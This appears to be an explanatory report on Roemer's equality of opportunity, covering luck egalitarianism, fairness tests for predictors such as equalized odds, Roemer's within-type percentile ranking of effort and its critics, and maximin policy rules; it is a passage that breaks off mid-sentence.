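# Roemer's equality of opportunity as a template for algorithmic decisions

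## What equality of opportunity means, and how predictors are judged fair

Equality of opportunity is the idea that unequal results can be fair if people had the right kind of chance to do well. It is usually contrasted with equality of outcome, the idea that everyone should end up with the same amount of some good. Far more people accept equality of opportunity than equality of outcome, partly because they mean different things by "equality of opportunity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* orders the versions by how many influences on a person's success each one treats as unfair.

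In the 1990s the economist John Roemer gave one version of equality of opportunity a mathematical form. A government can use his method, with data on incomes or health, to work out which of its available policies comes closest to equalizing opportunity. Machine-learning researchers later used the method to judge software that makes predictions, such as who will repay a loan, and to design better software. But Roemer designed it to help policymakers choose policies such as tax schedules, which differ from predictors. Working out which parts of the method apply to predictors requires some terms from political philosophy and statistics.

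### Three conceptions

In 1962 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society in which warriors enjoy great prestige. Warriors had always come from the rich. Reformers then opened the competition to everyone and chose warriors by physical strength, but the rich kept winning because the poor were too undernourished to compete.

On the *formal* conception there is nothing left to complain about. Formal equality of opportunity requires that anyone may compete and that the best qualified candidate wins. Strength is a real qualification for a warrior, and the judges measured it honestly. (Terms vary here. The Stanford Encyclopedia's label for open competition on qualifications is "meritocratic", and it keeps "formal" mainly for thinner rules against legal bars and discrimination. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, used "formal" for the open competition itself, and writers on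 algorithms tend to follow him.)

Rawls thought the formal conception too weak. His *fair equality of opportunity* adds that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever social class they come from. The poor children therefore need food, and they may need more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia extends the story to a test that includes agility and sword skills, which only the schools of the rich teach. If every school taught them, rich parents would start paying for private tuition, and class would again affect the result.

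Even if someone did close off all of them, a child born frail would still lose to a child born strong, and neither child chose their body. *Luck egalitarians* regard that inequality as unfair for the same reason that the class inequality was. They think only a person's own responsible choices should affect how well they fare. This principle is much more demanding than Rawls's. It is also broader, since it usually concerns how people's lives go overall, so a luck egalitarian needn't insist that the frail child become a warrior. Society could compensate the child in some other way.

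### From Rawls to Roemer

*Luck Egalitarianism* (Knight, 2013) traces the origin of the view to Rawls. Rawls objected that even fair equality of opportunity lets the "natural lottery" of talent, whose results are morally arbitrary, determine who gets what. He proposed that inequalities are acceptable when they benefit the worst off, rather than only when they result from people's choices. He measured this benefit in "primary goods", the all-purpose means that people need whatever they want from life. Responsibility enters only indirectly, because society supplies these goods and people are responsible for the life plans they use them to pursue.

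In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made responsibility central to the debate about equality. He separated *option luck*, the outcome of a deliberate gamble, from *brute luck*, which falls on people who took no such gamble. Buying shares that rise is good option luck, while being hit by an unforeseeable meteorite is bad brute luck. Someone who could have insured against a risk but declined has also gambled, so the result is option luck. Brute luck is therefore luck that a person neither chose nor could have insured against, and Dworkin held that this kind calls for redistribution.

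But nobody can insure against being born with a disability. Dworkin therefore proposed an imaginary insurance market in which people know their own preferences but not which body or family they will get, and all have the same sum to spend on cover. The cover they would have bought determines what society owes them. This device can go badly wrong, as Roemer and Trannoy (2013) show in *Equality of opportunity*, a survey written for economists. In their example, Andrea and Bob have the same attitude to risk, but Bob's constitution turns money into welfare at half Andrea's rate. If both are only moderately risk-averse, the market gives Andrea two thirds of their combined wealth, because money does her more good, and leaves one third for Bob, whom the scheme was supposed to compensate. With logarithmic utility they would split the money equally, and Bob would get more than half only if they were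 even more risk-averse. When presented with the example in 1985, Dworkin replied that he would not use the device in such cases, but Roemer and Trannoy doubt that anyone could say in advance which cases those are.

In 1989 two philosophers reached similar conclusions without the insurance market. Richard Arneson proposed that people should face options with equivalent prospects of satisfying their preferences, and that later gaps are fair if they come from voluntary choice or negligence. G. A. Cohen thought Dworkin had misplaced the limits of personal responsibility, since people don't choose all of their preferences. Someone who grows up poor and struggles at an ill-equipped school may come to dislike education, and even to regard the dislike as part of who they are. Dworkin would presumably hold this person responsible for the low wage that follows, but Cohen would not.

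Cohen left no procedure for working out what such a person is owed. Roemer supplied one in 1993 and developed it in a 1998 book. In his account, the *outcome* is whatever good is in question, such as income or health. *Circumstances* are the features of people or their surroundings for which society does not hold them responsible, and people who share the same circumstances form a *type*. *Effort* is everything else that affects people's outcomes and for which they are responsible, so it covers far more than hard work. Roemer counts differences in outcome between types as unfair and differences within a type as fair. Because he accepts Cohen's point that circumstances shape effort, he compares people by their rank within their own type rather than by the number of hours they put in.

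Roemer and Trannoy leave each society to decide what counts as a circumstance, and describe this answer as political rather than metaphysical. An economist can therefore do the calculation without first settling whether people have free will. But two societies can reach opposite verdicts from identical data, and the theory provides no way to determine which is right. Roemer argues in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* that children below an age of moral consent are not responsible for what they do. If that age is sixteen, a fifteen-year-old's school grades are a circumstance, even if the child worked hard for them.

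Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of luck egalitarianism, coined the name in 1999 for a group of theorists in which she included Roemer and Dworkin, though Dworkin said that he did not belong. She objected that the view denies help to people who suffer through their own mistakes, such as an uninsured driver who crashes through carelessness and is badly hurt. It also seems to leave people who give up wages to look after children or the sick with no claim to help, since they chose to do so. Defenders have a good answer about the carers, whose choice usually reflects a division of labour between men and women that none of them chose. The driver is a harder case, and most luck egalitarians fall back on saying that fairness is one value among several and that a decent society will treat his injuries anyway.

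Anderson also complained that officials would have to pry into people's lives to find out what was their own fault. Roemer replies that a health ministry can learn what it needs from a small random sample and then give the same treatment to everyone with the same disease. That seems right for a ministry setting budgets, but it is less reassuring when the decision-maker already scores people one at a time.

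### What a predictor is

A *predictor* is a rule, usually learned from past records, that estimines something not yet known about a person. Suppose a bank is deciding on loans. For each past borrower it has *features*, such as income and previous debts, and a *label*, written Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if they defaulted. A learning program finds a rule that connects features to labels. For a new applicant, the rule produces a *score*, such as 0.7, that estimates the chance of repayment. The bank picks a *threshold*, say 0.6, and predicts repayment for everyone above it. This yes-or-no *prediction* is written Ŷ. The *decision* is what the bank does next. Here it lends whenever Ŷ is 1, but it could use the same scores differently, for instance by charging riskier borrowers more or by setting different thresholds for different people. When Roemer's theory is applied to this case,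 the policy is the predictor and the decision rule together.

Philosophers use "equality of opportunity" both for a constraint on individual selection decisions and for an ideal about how a whole society distributes success. Luck egalitarianism fits the second use most naturally, but work on predictors has mostly kept to the first. In *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) criticize researchers for concentrating on fair contests at single points of decision and almost entirely overlooking people's chances over a lifetime. Roemer's theory concerns fairness among applicants, whereas a bank wants the applicants most likely to repay, much as a meritocrat wants the most skilled surgeon. Roemer thinks both considerations matter.

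### Three tests of a predictor

Researchers commonly test a predictor by comparing how it treats different groups. Suppose 100 people from the east of a city and 100 from the west apply to the bank, with these results:

| | East | West |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 16 |
| Would default, refused | 40 | 64 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

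(A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The table pretends that it does.)

**Statistical parity** holds when each group receives each decision at the same rate, that is, when P(Ŷ = 1) is the same in both groups. The bank's predictor fails this test because it approves 50 of 100 applicants from the east and 32 of 100 from the west.

**Equalized odds** holds when, among people with the same true label, each group receives each prediction at the same rate. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), and the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), must both be equal across groups. Of those who would repay, the bank approves 40 of 50 in the east and 16 of 20 in the west, which is 80% in both. Of those who would default, it approves 10 of 50 in the east and 16 of 80 in the west, which is 20% in both, so the predictor satisfies equalized odds.

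**Predictive value parity** reverses the condition. Among people with the same prediction, the share whose true label is positive must be the same in each group, so that P(Y = 1 | Ŷ) matches. In the east, 40 of the 50 approved applicants would repay (80%), compared with 16 of 32 in the west (50%). Among the refused, 10 of 50 eastern applicants (20%) would have repaid, compared with 4 of 68 western ones (about 6%). The predictor therefore fails this test too. Some writers, including Arif Khan and colleagues, apply the test only to positive predictions, and the predictor would fail that version as well.

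In general, no predictor passes all three tests, because the groups have different *base rates*, the share of applicants who would repay (50% in the east and 20% in the west). If the error rates match, the odds that an approved applicant repays are the group's original odds of repayment multiplied by a common factor (here 80/20, or 4), so approvals must be less reliable in the group with worse original odds. If the bank instead makes the approval rates match, it must lend to more western applicants who are likely to default or refuse more eastern applicants who would repay, and then the error rates or the reliability of its predictions must differ.

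In special cases, a predictor can satisfy two of these criteria at once. One that never erred would satisfy equalized odds and predictive value parity, but not statistical parity, because it would approve 50% of one group and 20% of the other. Tossing a coin for each applicant would satisfy statistical parity and equalized odds, but it would be useless. According to Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a controversy over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, prompted two sets of researchers to prove independently that equalized odds and predictive value parity conflict.

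Arif Khan and colleagues interpret the clash as a moral fact expressed in statistics. They treat base rates as a rough proxy for life chances, so no contest can be fair in every sense when the contestants have not had comparable lives. This view has some merit, but it assumes that the difference in base rates comes from a difference in life chances. The gap between 50% and 20% might partly reflect how the bank records defaults, as well as differences in life chances.

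In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a criterion they called "equality of opportunity", but it differs from Roemer's. It requires only that true positive rates match, which is half of equalized odds. Their method sets a separate threshold for each group where necessary, and can choose randomly between thresholds to make the rates exactly equal. The predictor in the table meets this criterion because its true positive rate is 80% for both groups, and it would still do so if the bank approved 48 of the 80 western defaulters instead of 16.

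The deeper difference is that Hardt and his co-authors' criterion leaves out the people who would default. It compares only good borrowers in the east with good borrowers in the west, so it can be satisfied even if western applicants default more often purely because of where they grew up. Roemer starts from that possibility. If the side of the city is a circumstance, he will not hold western applicants responsible for belonging to a group in which fewer people can repay.

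## How Roemer compares people by percentile within their type

A lender can excuse western applicants for the group they belong to and still treat them differently from one another. Some would repay and some would default, and Roemer thinks part of this difference is their own doing. He isolates that part by ranking people within their types, and he considers two people from different types to have tried equally hard if they hold the same rank.

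### From a list of circumstances to a rank

Roemer explained the method to general readers in a 1995 essay for the Boston Review. His example is a society deciding how much of a smoker's medical bill to pay. Its members want to hold smokers responsible for smoking, but only to the extent that smoking was within the smokers' control.

They start by naming the outcome, which here is a life free of lung cancer, or at least free of the cost of treating it. They then list the circumstances that influence whether people smoke. Roemer's list is age, ethnicity, gender and occupation. (People have some say in their occupation. Roemer raises this worry about class and education, and counts them as circumstances anyway because people don't consider how such choices will affect their smoking.)

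People who share all the listed circumstances form one type. Sixty-year-old white women who are college professors are one type, and sixty-year-old Black men who are steelworkers are another. The number of types grows quickly as circumstances are added. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2024), Roemer takes three circumstances with two values each (sex, race, and a rural or urban background) and two with four levels each (parental income and IQ), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 types. In a population of a million, the average type would have about 8,000 people. He wants types to be large so that the pattern of results within each one reflects its circumstances rather than chance. He also wants a social-scientific theory of how those circumstances cause the results.

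Roemer next finds the distribution of years spent smoking within each type. He supposes that the median professor smoked for 8 years and the median steelworker for 30. Each person then gets an effort percentile, π, within their type. Effort here means restraint, so people who smoked for fewer years rank higher. A professor who smoked for longer than 80% of her type has π = 0.2, while the median professor and the median steelworker both have π = 0.5.

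Finally, Roemer compares people across types at equal percentiles. The professor who smoked for 8 years and the steelworker who smoked for 30 are each at the median of their type, so they have the same π, and Roemer says they acted with comparable responsibility. If society pays her whole bill for lung cancer, it should pay his whole bill too. A professor and a steelworker who each smoked for longer than 80% of their type should also get the same help, though on less favourable terms than the medians. Society will spend far more on steelworkers than on professors, because people who smoke for thirty years get cancer more often. Roemer adds in a note that equal help may not mean equal sums, since professors and steelworkers have different incomes partly for reasons they did not choose.

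Roemer (2002) describes the aim as a policy under which a person's final condition depends, as far as possible, only on effort. In this report, *strict percentile equality* means that people at the same effort percentile have the same outcome, or the same distribution of outcomes, whatever their type. Roemer concedes in the smoking essay that society can't achieve this at every percentile at once, so a government also needs a way to rank policies that fall short.

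His later example replaces smoking with income. Jack's type is white men from advantaged backgrounds, and Jill's is Black women from disadvantaged ones. Both are at the 60th percentile of income for their own type. Roemer concludes that they exerted the same degree of effort, even if Jack studied for many more hours. He adds that this only makes sense if there is a causal explanation of why Jill's circumstances made studying harder.

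The method can also rank people differently when their records look identical. The philosopher David Jenkins, in *Effort as Responsibility*, imagines that the median member of a disadvantaged type spends 2 years in education after age sixteen, while the median member of an advantaged type spends 5. On Roemer's view, someone from the disadvantaged type who completes 5 years has tried harder than the median member of the advantaged type and deserves a higher wage.

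### Why nobody answers for the distribution

Roemer's justification starts from the premise that people aren't responsible for their type, which is true by construction because only circumstances define a type. The distribution of smoking among steelworkers is a characteristic of the group, and in a large group no single member can noticeably change it. So if a man isn't responsible for being a steelworker, he isn't responsible for belonging to a type in which half the members smoke for more than thirty years.

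That leaves his position in that distribution. The other steelworkers share every circumstance on the list, so those circumstances can't explain why he smoked less than they did. Roemer attributes the difference to the steelworker's own choice.

If every sixty-year-old steelworker had smoked for thirty years, there would be no differences among them to attribute to effort. Roemer would say that they never really had the option of not smoking, although nothing physically prevented it.

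This is a good argument against comparing raw years of smoking across types, but it doesn't by itself justify using percentiles, because there are other ways to allow for a type's distribution. A ministry could count how many years each person smoked above or below the median for their type. Suppose the professor who smoked for longer than 80% of her type smoked for 12 years, 4 more than her type's median, while the steelworker who smoked for longer than 80% of his type smoked for 42 years, 12 more than his type's median. They did equally badly by percentile, but he did three times as badly by distance from the median.

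Roemer can answer that the spread of a distribution belongs to the type just as much as its median does, so the steelworker isn't responsible for the spread either. Percentiles adjust for the whole distribution, as this argument requires. But they record only people's rank within their type, so someone who is barely ahead of the next person gets the same credit as someone who is ahead by a decade.

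### Reading effort from outcomes

How hard Jack and Jill tried is harder to measure than years of smoking, so Roemer uses each person's percentile in the income distribution of their type as their effort percentile.

Roemer and Trannoy set out the conditions under which this works. Let e be a person's level of effort and φ the policy in force. Write uᵗ(e, φ) for the outcome of someone in type t, and Gᵗ(e) for the share of that type whose effort is e or less under the policy. The person's effort percentile is then

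π = Gᵗ(e).

Suppose that outcomes always rise with effort. Then the members of type t whose outcome is no better than uᵗ(e, φ) are exactly those whose effort is no greater than e, and they make up a share π of the type. So someone at the 60th percentile of income within their type is also at the 60th percentile of effort, and a researcher with income data doesn't have to observe effort.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. Extra effort must improve the outcome, which excludes what Roemer calls useless effort, such as studying hard from the wrong syllabus. Luck must also not change how people rank within their type. If one of two equally diligent members of Jill's type happens to meet a future employer on a train, she will appear to have tried harder.

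Everyone in the type must also have faced the same policy. If the state funded some of their schools better than others, pupils at the better-funded schools would earn more for the same effort and would seem to have worked harder. Roemer therefore counts the difference in policy as another circumstance and splits the type.

Effort also has to be a single number, although it often has several parts. In the life-expectancy example in Roemer's *How to equalize opportunities* (2009), it includes smoking, eating and exercise habits. Roemer and Trannoy suggest running a regression to estimate how much each part contributes to the outcome, then using the estimates as weights in an index of effort.

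Other economists call the use of outcome ranks to measure effort the "Roemer Identification Assumption". Roemer and Trannoy find the name lofty for the simple idea that society should not hold people responsible for the distribution of effort in their type. That idea gives a moral reason to measure effort by rank, but it doesn't support the assumption's empirical claim that the person at the 60th percentile of income within their type is also at the 60th percentile of effort. This claim will be badly wrong wherever luck moves many people up or down the income ranking.

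### Does equal rank show equal responsibility?

Even if a researcher could observe effort perfectly, a tenth of each type would fall in that type's bottom tenth and a tenth in its top tenth. Percentiles within types can therefore never show that one type is, on the whole, more responsible than another. This follows from the ranking method, not from anything Roemer discovered about steelworkers and professors. If responsibility is a capacity that varies from person to person, equal ranks indicate equal amounts of it only when the capacity is distributed the same way in every type.

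Suppose we could score self-control from 1 to 10. Steelworkers score between 1 and 5, professors score between 6 and 10, and within each type people with more self-control smoke less. A steelworker who scores 3 and a professor who scores 8 are both at the median of their type, so Roemer counts them as equally responsible. This seems right if growing up poor lowered the steelworker's self-control, because his score is then another effect of his circumstances. It seems wrong if people with more self-control are more likely to become professors. The professor's self-control then helps explain why she is in her type, but she gets no credit for that because Roemer compares her only with other professors. The problem remains even if she never thought about smoking when she chose her career, since self-control could still have helped her become a professor.

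*Roemer on Equality of Opportunity* (2001), a Caltech working paper, makes the objection in general terms. When factors people are responsible for correlate with factors they aren't responsible for, sorting people into types and ranking them within each type conflates the two. Roemer has a good reply when the circumstance is race or parental income. People don't choose these types, so a difference in effort between types can't come from the choices people made to enter them. The reply is much weaker for occupation, or for the part of a city where someone lives now.

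Even when circumstances are fixed at birth, some people think that effort encouraged by an upbringing is still a person's own. Jenkins mentions a case from an exchange between Roemer and the political philosopher Brian Barry, about Asian children whose families press them to study hard. Suppose the median child in this type studies 20 hours a week, while the median child outside it studies 10. Roemer attributes the extra 10 hours to the type, so he thinks the two children deserve the same. The opposing view, which economists usually associate with Barry, is that the child who studied for 20 hours deserves more because they did the work, whatever led them to do it.

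Barry would have society compensate for the direct effects of circumstances, such as a school without a laboratory or an employer who discriminates, but not for differences in hours of study, even between types. Roemer would compensate for both. His principle excuses the children Cohen had in mind, who study for only 5 hours because their bad schools made them dislike education. The same principle discounts half the work of the child who was pressed to study hard, which does seem harsh. But anyone who wants to excuse the children who study little and also give the pressed child full credit has to explain why upbringing can excuse too little work but can't reduce the credit for hard work.

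Jenkins reports that Mathias Risse (2002), in *What Equality of Opportunity Could Not Be*, used Roemer's own principle to object to the percentile measure. People are not responsible for what other members of their type do, but their percentile depends on it. If many of the steelworkers who smoked more than a given man had quit early, he would rank worse for restraint without having smoked any more himself. Roemer conceded in a 2003 article that people cannot control others' efforts, but replied that they can control their own, and that this can take them to any position within their type. Jenkins thinks this answers Risse, provided that every member really can reach every position.

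Jenkins doubts that it is. He imagines two students at the same low percentile of their respective types. One attends a top private school and is idle. The other lives in a town with few jobs and a lot of crime, and has concluded that mediocrity is the best she can hope for. Most of her classmates face the same conditions without losing heart, so she ranks low, and the procedure treats this as lack of effort. Jenkins objects that "she didn't try as hard" misdescribes what went wrong, though he does not want to excuse her completely. High ranks can mislead too. A girl from the same town might reach the 90th percentile because she is desperate to get out, even though she would have coasted in a comfortable suburb.

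He has a similar complaint about the smokers. A sociable steelworker whose friends smoke needs restraint to stop at a couple of cigarettes a night. A solitary one goes straight home after work and is never tempted. Among the professors, the sociable one never has to resist because her friends don't smoke, while a solitary colleague has a couple of cigarettes to relieve stress. The solitary steelworker and the sociable professor rank high for restraint they never needed to exercise.

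Roemer could add sociability to the list of circumstances, and Jenkins admits that finer types would meet part of his objection. But he doubts that any list could cover all the chance events that shape people's lives. A professor might enjoy her colleagues at one university, then move to another full of hard-nosed libertarians and start smoking alone. A child might happen to see the astronomer Carl Sagan on television and become a scientist. Jenkins does not expect such luck to even out within a type, because a single lucky event can change a person's whole life. A list that included all such events would put each person in a separate type.

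These cases are a weaker objection to Roemer than Jenkins supposes, at least where policy is concerned. If hopelessness is common in poor schools and rare in private ones, it lowers the whole distribution of the poor type, and Roemer already says that its members aren't responsible for that. He can still justify spending more on the school, but he can't easily justify comparing the discouraged girl with the classmates who outrank her.

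The philosopher Susan Hurley asked a question that bears on comparisons between types: if luck shaped most of a person's life, what would they have chosen without it? Asking what a steelworker would have done as a professor means asking about somebody with a very different life. Jenkins replies that Roemer needn't say, because he measures how people react to circumstances they actually share. That is a fair defence of rankings within a type. But Roemer also says that Jack and Jill, who belong to different types, tried equally hard, and nothing in the data shows that Jill would have matched Jack's income if she had had his start. Roemer needs only the weaker claim that, once we set their types aside, we have no remaining reason to favour either of them.

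Hurley would question even the step from there to equal treatment. According to Times Higher Education's *Just deserts come with a topping of luck*, a review of her work, she argued that not being responsible for a difference between them does not make people responsible for its absence. A luck egalitarian can respond that equality is the starting point and departures from it need a reason. Roemer gave up that response in 2003, when he wrote, in a passage Jenkins quotes, that the fundamental idea in his theory is deservingness, not equality. In the 2024 paper he associates an emphasis on desert with the right-wing use of the theory, so he may now want to rely less on desert.

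### Roemer's pragmatic defence

Roemer complains that philosophers delight in inventing cases where a circumstance missing from the model makes someone look lazy. He thinks such cases hold social science to a standard that suits only ideal theory. Every model leaves something out, modellers must use intuition to decide what, and policymakers need results that are approximately right for a population.

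Anderson complained that officials would pry and called their judgments of people's responsibility "demeaning". The philosopher Norman Daniels raised a similar worry about privacy. Roemer replies with the example of a health ministry that wants rich and poor people to live equally long. Both groups get cancer, only the poor get tuberculosis, and healthier habits reduce the risk of either disease. The ministry can treat everyone with the same disease alike and still help the poor by spending more of its fixed budget on tuberculosis. Roemer admits that equal treatment excludes some policies that would narrow the gap in life expectancy, but he thinks privacy and trust between doctors and patients can be worth that loss.

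This is a good answer to the charge of intrusion, but a weaker one to the charge that the judgments are demeaning. Under the smoking policy, officials publicly expect less restraint from steelworkers than from professors. Roemer can say that the expectation describes the type and implies nothing about any particular steelworker, but a steelworker who never smoked might still resent it. Refining the types could make this problem worse. To treat Jenkins's discouraged student fairly, officials might have to count people's ability to cope with injustice as one of their circumstances, and Jenkins asks whether it is right to sort people that way at all.

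Roemer is willing to expand the list of factors that define a type as evidence comes in. In the 1995 essay he mentions the discovery that cigarette manufacturers had long known that nicotine was addictive and that many had added more of it to their tobacco. If doctors could measure each person's inborn susceptibility to addiction, he says, society should add it to the list. This would change people's ranks. A steelworker who smoked for 30 years is at the median of his old type, but he might be unusually restrained among steelworkers who are prone to addiction.

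The list of circumstances has to stop somewhere, though, because nobody can be ranked within a type that has only one member. Roemer limits the list by appealing to a view about responsibility. When he was measuring equality of opportunity in several countries, a collaborator suggested treating people's brain scans as circumstances, and he strongly opposed the idea. Roemer is a *compatibilist*: he thinks people can be responsible for their actions even if physical causes explain everything they do. Every action, responsible or not, has some brain state behind it, so finding the brain state doesn't show that the person couldn't help it. He would excuse someone on the basis of such data only if it came with a causal theory of the action.

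Roemer leaves each society to make its own list of circumstances, which is why he called his 1993 theory "pragmatic". He expects Americans to list fewer circumstances than Swedes would. He also thinks these terms clarify political arguments. In the American debate over affirmative action, people who want universities to consider poverty instead of race are disagreeing about the list, while those who want places to go to the applicants with the most predicted merit are rejecting equality of opportunity itself, as Roemer understands it.

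But a society's view of responsibility can be wrong. *Justice and the Grey Box of Responsibility* argues that even when an act meets all of a society's conditions for responsibility, the response to it can be unjust because those conditions were insufficient. If a society left parental income off its list of circumstances, officials who followed Roemer's steps correctly would still attribute poor children's lower marks to lack of effort.

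The statement that Jack and Jill tried equally hard can be a measurement of something about them, in which case all of the objections above apply. It can also be an instruction to treat them as if they did, from a society that has agreed to excuse people for their race, sex and upbringing, and for nothing else. Most of the objections then no longer apply, but someone who thinks the society is wrong about what to excuse people for has no reason to follow the instruction.

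## What a policy is asked to maximise

A government that accepts Roemer's comparison still has to choose among policies that nearly all fall short of strict percentile equality.

The function vₜ(π, φ) gives the average outcome of people at percentile π of type t under policy φ. In *Equalizing Opportunities for Human Development (in One Country)*, Roemer (2000) sorts young workers into three types by whether their parents had primary, secondary or tertiary education. The outcome is the wage, and the policy is how the state divides its education budget. For workers whose parents had only primary education, vₜ(0.5, φ) is the average wage at the 50th percentile of their type. Plotting wages against percentiles gives one rising curve per type. Roemer expects that in virtually every country the curve for children of the most educated parents is highest at every percentile, and the curve for children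 of the least educated is lowest.

Strict percentile equality requires the curves to coincide:

vₛ(π, φ) = vₜ(π, φ) for all types s and t and every percentile π.

Each curve plots a type's wages from lowest to highest, so the curves coincide if and only if the types have the same distribution of wages. Wages within a type can still differ by any amount.

### Why Roemer gives up equality

A bank can achieve strict percentile equality by refusing every applicant. People at the same rank then get the same outcome whichever side of the city they come from, because nobody gets a loan. Philosophers call equalising outcomes at a low level *levelling down*, and Roemer and Trannoy want to rule it out.

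Roemer therefore replaces equality with a *maximin*, which means making the smallest of several quantities as large as possible. At a single percentile π, he would choose the policy φ that maximises

minₜ vₜ(π, φ),

the outcome of whichever type does worst at that percentile. Cutting the wages of the better-off types doesn't raise this minimum, so levelling down gains nothing.

But the maximin gives up more equality than this. Suppose that at some percentile one type gets 4 and another gets 5, and that a new policy would give them 4.1 and 50. The new policy is better by the maximin because the minimum rises, even though the gap between the types grows from 1 to 45.9. Roemer describes his aim as squeezing the curves together, but this policy would push them apart. He can reply that both types gain, which is a good reply to a complaint about how the worse-off type fares, but not to one about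 the gap.

A second difficulty is that, in general, no single policy is best at every percentile. Money for primary schools might do most for the 10th percentile of the disadvantaged type, while university places might do most for the 90th. Roemer points out that solving the maximin at one percentile determines how the whole budget is spent, and solving it at another will usually lead to a different allocation, so he needs a compromise.

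### Three compromises

The **mean-of-minimums rule** takes the worst type's outcome at each percentile and averages these over percentiles. The government chooses the policy that solves

max over φ of ∫₀¹ minₜ vₜ(π, φ) dπ.

On the graph, the policy maximises the area under whichever type's curve is lowest at each percentile. The lowest curve may belong to different types at different percentiles.

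The **minimum-of-means rule**, which the economist Dirk Van de gaer proposed in 1993, reverses the two steps. The government averages each type's outcomes first and then looks at the type with the lowest average:

max over φ of minₜ ∫₀¹ vₜ(π, φ) dπ.

The remaining compromise is to find the best policy φ_π for each percentile π separately and adopt the average of these policies, ∫₀¹ φ_π dπ. This makes sense when a policy is a list of sums of money, but much less sense when the best policy for low ranks builds a hospital in the north and the best policy for high ranks builds one in the south. The average would then be to build half a hospital in each place.

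Roemer has mostly used the mean-of-minimums rule. Roemer and Trannoy present it as the approach of both his 1993 article and his 1998 book, and he proposes it again in the 2000 paper as a second-best solution. Roemer (2002) calls it his "usual choice" and defines the equal-opportunity policy by it. But in a footnote he sets out the other two compromises and says that he has no strong preference among the three, and that ease of computation sometimes recommends one over the others. (The machine-learning researcher Hoda Heidari and her co-authors, who carried his model over to predictors, also optimise a maximin.)

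The mean-of-minimums rule can require very unequal spending. Roemer and the labour economist Julian Betts applied it to American schools, dividing pupils into four types by the schooling of their more educated parent. With a budget of about $2,500 per pupil, the state would spend $4,770 on each pupil whose more educated parent had less than eight years of schooling, and $3,030 on each pupil in the next type up.

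### When the rules disagree

For any given policy, the mean of minimums never exceeds the minimum of means. To prove this, pick any type s. At every percentile, the worst type's outcome is no higher than the outcome of type s:

minₜ vₜ(π, φ) ≤ vₛ(π, φ).

Averaging both sides over percentiles preserves the inequality:

∫₀¹ minₜ vₜ(π, φ) dπ ≤ ∫₀¹ vₛ(π, φ) dπ.

This is true of every type, including the one with the lowest average, for which the right-hand side is the minimum of means.

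Suppose one type is worst off at every percentile. The mean of minimums is then that type's average. No other type can have a lower average, so the minimum of means is the same number. If some type is worst off at every percentile under every available policy, the two rules recommend the same policy.

Roemer and Trannoy's health ministry is in this position. A quarter of its population is poor, and it has $3,000 per person to spend. However it divides the money between cancer and tuberculosis, the poor have shorter lives at every rank, because they are more prone to both diseases. Under both rules, the ministry should therefore maximise the average life expectancy of the poor. It does so by spending $686 on each case of cancer and $13,027 on each case of tuberculosis. To maximise average life expectancy in the whole population, it would spend $1,915 and $10,571 instead. On Roemer and Trannoy's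 formulas, however, the average gap in life expectancy between rich and poor is only about seven days under the first budget and about eleven under the second.

The rules can disagree only if the curves cross under at least one policy. Roemer expects that they will normally cross under the policy his rule recommends, even in a country where they don't cross today. A state that keeps raising the lowest curve will eventually push parts of it above another one.

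Suppose there are two types, A and B, of equal size, and each has a low-effort half and a high-effort half. The government must choose between two policies:

| | Low-effort half | High-effort half | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy 1, type A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Policy 1, type B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy 1, lower of the two | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Policy 2, type A | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Policy 2, type B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
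| Policy 2, lower of the two | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Policy 2 is better under the mean-of-minimums rule, with a value of 4.5 against 3.5 for policy 1, but policy 1 is better under the minimum-of-means rule, with 5 against 4.5 for policy 2.

Under policy 1 the two types do equally well on average, but only because two gaps cancel out. Low-effort members of A get 3 less than low-effort members of B, and high-effort members of A get 3 more than high-effort members of B. For Roemer these are two separate injustices. The low-effort members of A, who get 2, receive no share of the 8 that high-effort members of A get, and they have done nothing to deserve less than people of the same effort rank in B.

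By 2013 Roemer had become stricter about which rule to use. He and Trannoy argue that the most unfairly treated people are those who have the lowest outcome of any type at their rank, and that one policy can be better than another only if it makes some of these people better off. Policy 1 fails this test against policy 2, because it lowers the minimum in the low-effort half from 4 to 2 and leaves the minimum in the high-effort half at 5. Anyone who prefers policy 1 must therefore reject the test, which is why Roemer and Trannoy say that the minimum-of-means rule falls outside their general approach.

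Van de gaer defended his rule in 2007, when he, Erwin Ooghe and Erik Schokkaert argued that the two rules express different ideals. Roemer's rule compensates people for their outcomes, while Van de gaer's equalises the sets of opportunities people face, with each type's set measured by its average outcome. Under policy 1, being born into A looks as good on average as being born into B to someone who doesn't yet know how hard they will try. This seems a sensible way to judge a school system on behalf of children who haven't started school.

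The minimum-of-means rule makes Roemer's ranking unnecessary. The integral of vₜ over all percentiles is the average outcome in type t, which a government can calculate without ranking anybody. Someone who adopts the rule still needs the list of circumstances, but doesn't need the claim that people at the same percentile of different types tried equally hard. A designer of predictors who uses the rule therefore only has to compare group averages.

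### How much should effort pay?

Now suppose two other policies both achieve strict percentile equality. Under policy 3, the low-effort half of every type gets 3 and the high-effort half gets 9. Under policy 4, they get 5 and 6. Nobody is worse off because of their type under either policy, so we can't choose between them on the basis of equal opportunity.

The mean-of-minimums rule does decide in favour of policy 3, which scores 6 against policy 4's 5.5. It can do so because it adds up outcomes across ranks, as utilitarians add up welfare across people. Roemer describes his objective function as egalitarian across types but utilitarian across effort levels.

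His argument about types supports only the egalitarian half of that description. It explains why Jill shouldn't get less than Jack, but not how much more either of them should get than an idler. Roemer generalised his rule in a 2012 article, and he and Trannoy concede that they have no theory of the reward that effort deserves. They insist only that a government rank policies by the lowest curve and count a higher one as better. Write m(π, φ) for minₜ vₜ(π, φ), the height of the lowest curve. One family of measures they allow is

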